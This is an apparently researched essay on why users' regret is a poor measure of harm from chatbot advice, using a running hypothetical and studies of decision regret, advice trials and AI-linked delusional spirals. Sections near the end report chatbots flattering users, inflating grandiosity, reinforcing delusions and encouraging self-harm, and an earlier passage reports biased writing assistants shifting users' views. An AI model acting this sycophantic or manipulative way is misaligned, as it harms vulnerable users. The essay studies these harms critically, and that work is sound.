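Regret also depends on what someone was advised to do. In *The Psychology of Preferences* (1982), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each miss out on $1,200. One considered switching to another company's shares but kept his own. The other sold the shares that would have made him the money. Most people think the second investor feels worse, although both now own the same shares. People find it easier to imagine not having done something unusual than having done it.

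A chatbot that encourages people to resign could lead to more regret than one that encourages them to stay, even if its advice is equally good. A survey might then make the cautious chatbot look safer only because people find it easier to accept the consequences of doing nothing.

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in *The Experience of Regret* (1995) that people regret their actions more in the short term but their inactions more in the long term. They may repair the damage from a bad action or find something good in it, but they can keep imagining greater benefits from a chance they never took. Six months after the conversation, Dana regrets resigning. If the chatbot had persuaded her to stay, she might have felt little regret then but a great deal at 60. The timing of a survey could determine which of two chatbots seems to give worse advice.

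Acting doesn't always cause more regret at first, because regret also depends on how justified the choice seemed. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues asked people about football coaches who lost a match after either changing their team or leaving it alone. If the team had won its previous match, people expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. If it had lost, they expected the coach who did nothing to feel more regret, because the earlier loss gave the coach a good reason to act.

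This result fits Connolly and Zeelenberg's theory, because people blame themselves less for a choice they had good reason to make. Dana would probably blame herself less for the same failure if she had left a job that was making her ill than if she had left one she liked.

The source of advice can also justify the decision to follow it. Suppose two people receive identical advice, one from an experienced accountant and the other from a chatbot, and both lose £5,000. The accountant's client can say they did what a careful person would do, but the chatbot user may find their choice harder to defend and so regret it more. If consulting a chatbot comes to seem as normal as consulting an accountant, this extra regret could disappear even if the advice doesn't improve.

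## Was it the AI, or the decision itself?

Dana could remember the conversation perfectly, judge the advice fairly and still blame the chatbot for something it didn't cause. When she says in September that she regrets "it", she might mean leaving her job, choosing catering, leaving before she had enough savings, or asking a chatbot instead of someone who had run a business. Only the last of these is directly about the AI. She could have regretted the others just as much if she had never used the chatbot.

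### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients rate five statements about a decision from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25, reverse the scores for the two unfavourable statements, and average all five. The result runs from 0 (no regret) to 100 in steps of 5. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* used the scale with 258 patients two weeks after a consultation. If Dana rated the same statements about resigning, her answers might look like this:

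| Statement | Dana's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Disagree (4) | 75 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Agree (2) | 75, after reversing |
| I would make the same choice again | Disagree (4) | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Neither (3) | 50, after reversing |
| The decision was a wise one | Neither (3) | 50 |

Her overall score is 65. It would be the same if a chatbot, her sister or nobody had encouraged her, because all five statements are about the choice, not how she reached it. That doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to know whether patients are content with an operation. But a high score among chatbot users shows only that they are unhappy with what they chose.

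A more detailed questionnaire can at least show what people regret. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes a version for patients' relatives, who say whether they wish the patient had chosen a different type of surgery, picked another surgeon or taken more time. Nobody had validated that version, but a similar one would let Dana say that she regrets leaving without savings and doesn't mind having asked a chatbot. It still wouldn't show whether she left without savings because of the chatbot.

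Regret on this scale is also only loosely related to how well someone's life is going. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that in Brehaut and colleagues' validation of the original scale, scores correlated at −0.40 to −0.67 with satisfaction with the decision, but only at −0.25 to −0.30 with overall quality of life. The validation also didn't check whether people give the same answers on two occasions, so a small change in someone's score between two surveys could be noise.

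### How often people regret decisions anyway

Almost any kind of decision leaves some people with regrets, and a survey of chatbot users will include some of these people. To tell how much regret the AI added, researchers need to know how often people regret the same kind of decision when they make it without AI.

Medicine has many such figures, and they vary widely. *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?* surveyed people after a minor throat procedure, while *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* surveyed people after gruelling treatment. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* asked Canadians with chronic pain about difficult health decisions.

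| Decision | People | No regret (0) | Mild regret (1–25) | Higher regret (above 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection into the vocal cords | 136 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Drug treatment given alongside radiotherapy | 103 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| Radiotherapy for head and neck cancer | 192 | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Decisions about chronic pain | 1,373 | 16% | 34% | 50% |

If half of a chatbot's users reported high regret about their treatment, that would be alarming if they had received a throat injection but ordinary if they had been treated for chronic pain.

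Some of these figures probably overstate regret in the everyday sense. The scale has no standard cut-off, but researchers commonly count any score above 0 as some regret and any score above 25 as an important level. A patient who agrees with the three favourable statements and disagrees with the two unfavourable ones, but not strongly, scores 25. That patient counts as having some regret despite saying they don't regret the decision. Changing one answer to neutral would raise the score to 30, which counts as an important level of regret. Among the throat patients, the statement that mentions regret had the lowest average score of the five (6.6), and the one about making the same choice again had the highest (about 15).

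None of these rates measures how many people regret leaving a job to start a business. For financial decisions, the closest figure is CFP Board's count of people who lost money through bad online advice, but it measures losses, not regret, and some of the advice may have come from AI.

Suppose 30% of people who leave a job to start a business without consulting an AI regret it within a year, compared with 36% of those who consult a chatbot. The excess over the 30% base rate is 6 percentage points, or one-sixth of the users who have regrets. A survey of users alone would report the full 36%.

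Even the excess over the base rate is a net figure. If the chatbot led 10% of its users into a decision they regret and steered another 4% away from one, the difference would still be 6 points. Comparing regret with a base rate therefore can't show how many people the chatbot affected, or which users' regret it caused.

### Who asks a chatbot?

Subtracting a base rate works only if users and non-users would have had equal regret without the chatbot. They often wouldn't, because people choose whether to ask. Someone who has nearly decided to resign may go to a chatbot for approval, or for help with the resignation letter.

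In the invented example below, 1,000 people are already leaning towards leaving their jobs and 1,000 are undecided. The chatbot has no effect on anyone: 80% of those leaning towards leaving and 20% of the undecided leave, whether or not they ask it. In every group, 30% of those who leave regret it. People leaning towards leaving are three times as likely as the undecided to ask the chatbot.

| | Asked a chatbot | Didn't ask |
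|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards leaving | 600 | 400 |
| Undecided | 200 | 800 |
| Left their job | 520 of 800 (65%) | 480 of 1,200 (40%) |
| Regret leaving | 156 of 800 (19.5%) | 144 of 1,200 (12%) |

Chatbot users are 63% more likely to leave and later regret it, although the chatbot changed nobody's mind. In this case, researchers could remove the false difference by comparing only people who left, since 30% of them regret it whether or not they used the chatbot.

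That correction fails if the people who ask a chatbot are also more prone to regret. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* found more regret among patients who had felt torn about the decision during the consultation. Someone who is torn also has more reason to consult a chatbot, so users could have more regrets than other people who made the same choice. But if people who ask a chatbot tend to research every decision thoroughly, they may choose better and have fewer regrets.

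People also influence what the chatbot tells them by how they phrase the question. Dana would probably get a different reply if she wrote "I'm finally going to do it, help me plan" than if she asked for the three most likely ways the business could fail. Two users of the same chatbot can therefore get opposite advice because they wanted different things from it.

### What would have happened instead?

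Whether the chatbot made Dana worse off depends on the alternative it is compared with. At least three are reasonable: she had no AI to consult, the AI gave a better answer, or she asked a friend or used a search engine instead. The choice of alternative changes the probability that she would have stayed in her job, which is part of the earlier formula for expected harm. These figures are again invented, and staying is still worth £20,000 to her.

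| What happens instead | Chance she stays | Expected harm | What the comparison is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no access to AI and decides in her own way | 10% | £2,000 | Estimating the damage that chatbots add |
| The chatbot asks about her savings and explains the risks | 40% | £8,000 | Finding out what the developer could have prevented |
| She asks her sister, who has long wanted her to leave | 5% | £1,000 | Deciding whether a chatbot is worse than a friend |
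| She searches online and reads about failed caterers | 25% | £5,000 | Deciding whether a chatbot is worse than a search engine |

All four estimates can be correct at once. A developer could truthfully reply to an £8,000 complaint that the conversation did only £2,000 of harm compared with having no chatbot.

The answers can even be opposite. Suppose a chatbot persuades one in ten users to drop a reckless plan, and a better one would have persuaded four in ten. Its users are better off on average than they would be without it, but many are worse off than they would have been with the better one.

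If chatbots disappeared, Dana would ask her sister, search online or think the decision over alone, so comparing her chatbot use with a world without AI means comparing it with a mix of these. If a study instead compares chatbot users with people who consulted nobody, its estimate of the chatbot's effect would include benefits and harms that any other adviser might also have produced.

Users who report regret may be making any of these comparisons. If Dana says "I should have asked my sister", she is comparing the chatbot with a friend, and if she says "it should have warned me", she is comparing it with a better chatbot. In either case she would answer yes to Uswitch's question about advice that "caused a real problem", so her answer wouldn't show which comparison she was making.

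Sometimes the AI affects only when a decision happens. Suppose Dana would have resigned in September anyway, but resigned in March because the chatbot encouraged her to. If the business would have failed just as badly later, the conversation cost her six months' salary, minus whatever the business paid her. If she would otherwise have resigned just a week after she did, it cost her a week's salary, with the same deduction. Her regret about resigning might be equally strong in both cases.

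A chatbot can also make someone more certain of a choice they have already made. Dana's employer might have offered her six months' unpaid leave, which she turned down because the conversation had left her certain of success. She would have left either way, but now she has no job to go back to. The earlier formula misses this harm because it assumes that the conversation could affect her only through the resignation. There is good evidence that chatbots can strengthen people's opinions in this way. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats had acted before the conversation, and the sycophantic chatbot still made them more convinced that they had been right.

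### Can people tell what influenced them?

No one can observe what Dana would have done without the chatbot, so researchers may ask her whether it changed her mind. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting such answers. It reviews earlier experiments, reports several small new ones, and argues that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements.

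In some studies, people failed to recognise something that had influenced their answers. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight sets of words, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

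In other cases, people reported an influence that didn't exist. A group of 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, which suggests both groups were relying on a general idea of what moves readers.

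An older experiment by Maier showed both errors together. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless, and all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

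Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A long conversation about resigning, held a week before the resignation, is both. Dana will probably name it if it changed her mind, but may name it even if it didn't. She is less likely to notice that the chatbot listed the advantages first, or that it never mentioned her pension.

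This evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and because naming a detergent takes much less thought than leaving a job. More recent work suggests that people know their own reasons better than those results imply. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the main studies, participants made 100 choices between rental homes or films that differed on nine features, such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

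The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained participants' actual choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't simply inferring their reasons from what they had picked. They were also more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

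These results are compatible with the older ones because they are about different things. Morris and colleagues tested how well people know the weights they use, not how well they know where those weights came from. Dana may know very well that independence mattered more to her than salary when she resigned, without knowing whether it mattered so much because the chatbot had kept returning to it.

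Experiments with AI suggest that people can easily miss this kind of influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, on AI writing suggestions that favoured one side of an issue. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The views of participants who used the assistant moved towards the AI's position, but most of them were unaware of the bias or its effect on them. Dana would probably notice the influence more easily than these participants did, because suggestions that appear in the middle of a sentence are easier to overlook than advice someone has asked for.

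### Asking about the difference

A question's wording can cause errors even when people have a fair idea of the answer. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a pollster asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. When asked how much their opinion has changed, many people state the opinion itself.

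Graham and Coppock tested this with a less famous politician, Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. One group read about the accusation and said whether it changed their support. Others took part in an experiment in which they all rated how likely they were to support Cornish on a seven-point scale, but only some of them read about the accusation first. The researchers then asked these participants to imagine they had been in the experiment's other group and rate him again.

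| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| "Did it change your support?" | 87% said less likely | 57% said no change |
| Experiment: actual effect on support | +0.02 points | −2.01 points |
| Imagining the other situation | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |

Answers to the direct question were almost the reverse of the truth. Democrats reported a large change, though they had barely supported Cornish to begin with. Most Republicans reported no effect, but the accusation greatly reduced Republican support for him. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question, but the same problem appeared in other cases. Across 20 comparisons, direct questions about change got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times, while asking people to imagine the alternative got it wrong three times. In two of those three, according to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, neither the imagined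 nor the actual effect was distinguishable from zero.

Dana could make the same substitution. If a researcher asks whether the chatbot made her more likely to resign, she may say yes because she regrets resigning. Under the alternative method, the researcher would first ask how likely she was to resign after the conversation, and then how likely she would have been without it. If she answered 95% and 85%, she would be crediting the chatbot with an increase of ten percentage points, which is a more modest but much more useful answer than a yes.

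Her estimate could still be wrong. Even with the better method, participants' guesses differed significantly from the experimental result in six of the 20 comparisons, and they answered within minutes of reading the information. Dana would answer six months later, after the business had failed. Graham and Coppock treat the answers as a measure of what people believe about causes.

### Who gets the blame?

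After a bad outcome, people may shift the blame to an adviser or take too much of it themselves. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants chose between an AI and a human expert in situations where the social norm favoured one or the other, and explained their regrets. They expressed regret more often after choosing the AI, whichever choice the norm favoured. This fits the earlier suggestion that following a chatbot is harder to defend than following an accountant.

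Their explanations included both kinds of blame. Some participants said they had overestimated the AI's abilities, which is partly a complaint about the AI and partly an admission of poor judgement. Others said they had chosen it because it was quicker and easier, or because they didn't want to bother an expert. Participants explicitly blamed the expert particularly when they had chosen the expert against a norm that favoured the AI. People seem more willing to blame an adviser when they need to explain an unusual choice, and their blame then shows little about the quality of the advice.

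Onlookers don't readily let people shift responsibility to an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had followed advice to behave selfishly or generously. They assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI. When the advice was selfish, the human's average score was 37.8 and the AI's was 35.7, and this difference explained about 0.2% of the variation in judgements. Participants didn't punish decision-makers less for following a human than for following an AI. They were judging selfishness, so they might be more sympathetic to someone like Dana, who mainly hurt herself. But if users see AI advice in a similar way, some who were misled by a chatbot will blame only themselves.

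Some people wrongly blame the chatbot and others wrongly blame themselves. These errors can cancel out in a total even when most of the reports blaming the chatbot are wrong. Suppose 100 people do badly after acting on a chatbot's advice, and the chatbot made the difference for 30 of them. Of those 30, 12 blame the chatbot and 18 blame themselves. Of the 70 who would have done the same anyway, another 18 blame the chatbot. A survey would find 30 people who blame the chatbot, which is the right number, but 18 of them are mistaken. A developer who read those 30 people's transcripts to find out what went wrong would mostly be studying conversations that made no difference.

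Sharma and colleagues told their classifier to count regret only when users connect their action to the AI. That requirement would exclude the 18 misled users who blame themselves, and it could include many of the 18 who wrongly blame the chatbot.

People also usually divide blame into shares that add up to 100%, but the effects of separate causes don't have to add up that way. Suppose Dana would have stayed if the chatbot had been more cautious, and would also have stayed if her boss hadn't insulted her that week. Either change would have saved her the full £20,000. If a survey researcher asked her what percentage of the result was the AI's fault, she might say 30%. Multiplying that by her loss would give £6,000, which isn't the answer to any of the comparisons above.

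### A randomised trial of personal advice

Random assignment avoids many of these problems because researchers can compare groups without asking anyone what caused what. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test of personal advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults.

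Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem. These versions differed in whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete steps, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and earlier answers. In the ninth, participants talked about their hobbies and interests. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

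After personal conversations, 75.6% said they had. After conversations about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The difference is

75.6% − 59.5% = 16.1 percentage points,

and 16.1 / 75.6 = 21%. So about a fifth of the reported following was due to having the personal conversation instead of the one about hobbies. The paper describes the same difference as a 27% increase, because it divides 16.1 by 59.5. A survey of people who had discussed personal problems would have found only the 75.6%, which makes the chatbot's hold over serious decisions look much greater than the comparison suggests.

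However, the chatbot also gave advice in the hobby conversations, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, so the 59.5% is not a no-AI baseline. The 16.1-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much using a chatbot changed people's behaviour. The subtraction also treats trying a new hobby and confronting a manager as the same kind of event.

Participants' reports that they followed advice don't show that the advice influenced them. A participant who already planned to exercise more could truthfully say that they had followed advice to do so. People were somewhat more likely to report following advice they had found surprising, which suggests that existing plans aren't the whole explanation. But Luettgau and colleagues didn't vary how surprising the advice was, and participants may have exaggerated how much of it they followed. People discussing careers reported following advice less often (64.8%)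 than people discussing health (73.0%). The stakes made no clear difference, and more than 60% of participants reported following even high-stakes advice.

The comparison group was most useful when Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better. After personal conversations, people who had followed the advice answered 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was nearly the same after conversations about hobbies, at 0.98 points, so the result isn't good evidence that the personal advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be both more inclined to follow advice and more likely to improve, or that some participants reported what they thought the researchers expected.

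A study of regret could wrongly blame the chatbot. If users who followed a chatbot's advice had more regrets than users who ignored it, the reason might be that impulsive people are more likely both to follow advice and to regret what they do.

The trial found no lasting difference in well-being between people who had discussed a problem and people who had discussed a hobby. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterward, but the gap had disappeared by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid individuals whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened, and found about 6–8% in each condition. A journalist who contacted only the people who had discussed problems could have found more than 100 whose mental health had declined in the weeks after an AI gave them advice. Some might sincerely have blamed the AI, even though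 people who had talked about hobbies got worse about as often.

We can learn little about bad advice from these results, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 people, or just under 1%, would have received at least one. Building the filter also showed how hard it is to define the better answer a chatbot should have given. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated how harmful sample replies were, and their agreement was only slight to fair, with a kappa of 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject.

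The trial also measured perceived benefit, not regret. Participants had a single conversation, mostly about fairly low-stakes problems, and said two or three weeks later whether the advice had made them feel better. Dana would only just have started her business at that point.

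## Which harms does regret miss, and when does it mislead?

Suppose the chatbot left Dana worse off. She could still tell a researcher in September that she has no regrets, perhaps because she is proud of having tried. A survey would then count her as unharmed. It would also count some unharmed people as harmed, and we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Why harmed users may report no regret

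To regret a decision, people have to see that another one would have turned out better. They can't see this while they still believe something false that a chatbot told them. Most of the users in whom Sharma and colleagues found a distorted belief still held it. Bond reports that when ChatGPT first told Micky Small it had been with her through several lifetimes, she thought this was "absolutely insane", but within weeks she believed it. If a researcher had surveyed her on the morning she set out to meet her soulmate, she would have had no regret to report.

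Careful thinking doesn't always protect users from false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates their beliefs perfectly on evidence, and finds that a chatbot that tends to agree with them can still make them confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to facts makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. A user misled in this way might later check every statement and find no error.

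Other people know how things turned out but have justified the choice to themselves. Dana might say that running a failed business taught her more than another year in her old job would have. A researcher who hears only her answer can't tell whether it is true or a rationalisation, like the flattering memories of chosen options that Lind and colleagues reviewed.

Some people never learn that they had a better option. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to save for retirement, and it might recommend a decent savings account without mentioning that many employers match pension contributions. If the user's employer would have added £100 a month, the omission costs the user £12,000 over ten years, before any growth. The user may still remember the advice as helpful.

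People who have died or are seriously ill can't report regret. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites almost 300 documented cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left users very confident of outlandish beliefs, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. The case count comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. According to Peoria Public Radio (2026), the group had about 200 members, including friends and relatives of people affected. The worst stories members told involved involuntary hospital stays, disappearances and deaths.

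Users' regret can also miss harm to other people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise after a dispute. A friend who never gets an apology is worse off, but surveys of users don't include the friend.

### What users and their families report

Asking people close to users can reveal what the users leave out. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Some described harm to their own mental health, and others harm to a relative, partner or friend. After the researchers removed duplicates and reports with too little detail, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts remained. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled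 disagreements.

The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). In 50 of those, they also found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Users' accounts were quite different from those of the people around them.

| Raters coded the report as describing | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
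| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Symptoms still continuing | 6.3% | 26.7% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Loss of insight means that someone no longer recognises that they are unwell or that their beliefs might be mistaken. Its frequency differed by 37.9 percentage points between first-hand and second-hand accounts. Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations. People who lack insight may be unable to recognise or report what is happening to them, in which case first-hand accounts miss many of them. Alternatively, the second-hand accounts may describe more severe or noticeable cases, because relatives write to a support group only when something has gone badly wrong.

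We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right. If second-hand cases were much more severe, we might expect many more hospital admissions among them, but the rates are nearly equal. On the other hand, relatives described far more broken relationships, and all four deaths by suicide were necessarily reported second-hand. First-hand respondents may also have been in hospital for other reasons, since more than half mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis that predated the episode.

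The recovery figures weakly support the first explanation. Eight people reported their own recovery, while no relative reported one. Relatives were also about four times as likely to describe ongoing symptoms. A person who writes that they lost insight must have regained at least some of it, so first-hand accounts of this problem come from people who have already partly recovered. A study that relied on users' regret would draw on the same people.

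Differences between the forms may have widened some of the gaps. The Human Line Project asked relatives directly whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said the AI was conscious. It didn't ask about loss of insight, so two raters inferred it from what the relatives wrote, and their initial agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.58). Morrin and colleagues also warn that an outcome may have happened even if a report doesn't mention it.

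Relatives miss things too. About a fifth of first-hand reports described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with one of the 90 second-hand reports. A partner may notice that someone has stopped sleeping or seeing friends, but usually hasn't read the conversations. If researchers used relatives' accounts instead of users', they would lose much of the evidence about what the chatbot did.

Morrin and colleagues don't estimate how common such harm is or conclude that chatbots caused it. Everyone in their sample chose to report harm, the accounts are retrospective, and nobody verified the diagnoses. They describe the results as preliminary signal detection, a term from drug safety for noticing a possible problem that needs proper study.

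### Interviews and chat logs

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which a web form doesn't allow. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) at Stanford interviewed nine people who said that intensive chatbot use had detached them from reality. Many had started with practical tasks, such as creative work or productivity. Over time they turned to the chatbot for emotional support or worked with it on grand theories, and some came to believe that it was alive. Some acted on these beliefs by contacting outsiders or seeking patents. Interviewees also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

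The researchers interviewed nine people for 60 to 90 minutes each, all recruited from an online community for those who had been through such "spirals". The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), quotes participants looking back. Two of their remarks, "Stupid" and "I was just wrong", express regret but blame only the speaker, and Sharma and colleagues' classifier wouldn't have counted either on its own.

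Another participant said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." That may be a sensible judgement about two uses of the same tool, or it may be a justification for a habit that did serious damage. Participants also described rejecting the concerns of family and others around them during the spiral. They would probably have defended the chatbot if researchers had interviewed them then.

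Researchers can check some of what people say against their chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The researchers say they interviewed many of these users in related work, and that the users' accounts corroborated the logs. Journalists had also investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events described in them.

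This agreement is encouraging, given the evidence that people misremember who came up with an idea. But Moore and colleagues mention it in a single sentence and don't say how closely they compared the two sources or how many details matched. The users had also kept their logs and could reread them before an interview. Dana might give an equally accurate account if she could reread her transcript.

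The logs support a common complaint, that chatbots inflate users' sense of their own importance. A participant in the Stanford interviews said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". In Moore and colleagues' logs, a language model classified 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas. For example, one chatbot told a user that their thought was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions.

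We don't know how unusual 37.5% is, because Moore and colleagues didn't analyse ordinary users' conversations for comparison. They also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so we can't use the study to estimate how often people who report such harm had delusions. The study also doesn't establish whether the chatbot's praise produced the delusions or was a response to them.

Even people who recognise that a chatbot misled them may not turn against it. One user in Moore and colleagues' study accused the chatbot of lying but decided to stay, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". If a survey asked whether they regretted the relationship, they could well say no. Another participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and the study could include that case only because a log survived.

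### Recruiting people because they have regrets

In May 2026 the Guardian asked to hear from people who regretted a decision they had made with a chatbot. A journalist can learn a great deal from the replies, but not how often such decisions go wrong. The request excluded people who were glad they followed a chatbot's advice and people who made the same mistake on their own.

Suppose 1,000 readers made a big decision with a chatbot, 1,000 made one without, and 100 in each group regret it. The chatbot made no difference to how often people had regrets, yet a call for stories of regret involving AI could bring in up to 100 from the first group and none from the second. It would also bring in 100 stories if 900 of the chatbot users had regrets but only 100 replied.

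The Human Line Project grew out of a similar search. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, looked on Reddit for posts about experiences like one he had witnessed, and messaged about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, and six of the replies involved deaths or hospital stays, he told Michigan Public (2026). That proportion can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because Brisson was looking for people in trouble. Generalizing from a sample chosen this way is an easier mistake to make when the sample is larger and the outcome less extreme.

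Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. The most common group of themes was difficulty controlling one's own use, which is unsurprising because one of the communities exists to discuss compulsive use. Different forums could have produced a different ranking. Zhu and colleagues defend such communities as an early warning of problems that developers and regulators haven't yet acknowledged. The data are better suited to that purpose than to ranking problems by how common they are.

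A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. They searched a public database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 described safety tests, and much of the remaining increase could come from greater use or more press attention.

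Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower limit on the true amount of harm. This works if the incidents are real, but neither reports of regret nor regret markers in transcripts set such a limit.

Individual accounts are good evidence that something can happen. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward.

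The man had no personal or family history of mental illness, and his doctors found no drug use or physical disorder. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time. His case is good evidence that delusions can develop during heavy chatbot use in someone with no known psychiatric history. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused them, because a first episode of mania can occur without a chatbot and can itself lead someone to write to a chatbot day and night.

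Østergaard's patient came to medical attention because he was ill, so the case didn't depend on him regretting anything. Hospital records can reveal people whom a call for regrets would miss. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports a study at a large medical centre where 61% of such cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Moore and colleagues cite another study, by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. However, these studies miss everyone who never sees a doctor.

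Users' reports can also lead to better tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 589 distinct conversation histories. When researchers give these histories to newer chatbots, many still behave in the same ways as the original chatbots, for example by encouraging a delusion. The test measures how a chatbot behaves in a situation that is known to have occurred, so it doesn't matter for this purpose that the 18 people are unrepresentative or that nobody knows what would have happened to them without a chatbot.

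### A million users

A survey can both miss harmed users and count unharmed ones. Suppose, for example, that a million people use a chatbot for advice and it harms 1% of them. When asked, 30% of the harmed users report a harmful decision they regret. So do 5% of the others, because they misremember the conversation, had bad luck or would have made the same decision anyway.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
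|---|---|---|---|
| Report harmful regret | 3,000 | 49,500 | 52,500 |
| Don't report it | 7,000 | 940,500 | 947,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the survey, 5.25% of users would report harm, more than five times the true rate. Only 3,000 of the 52,500 reports, or 5.7%, would be correct. Although it would overstate the rate of harm, the survey would miss 70% of the people the chatbot harmed.

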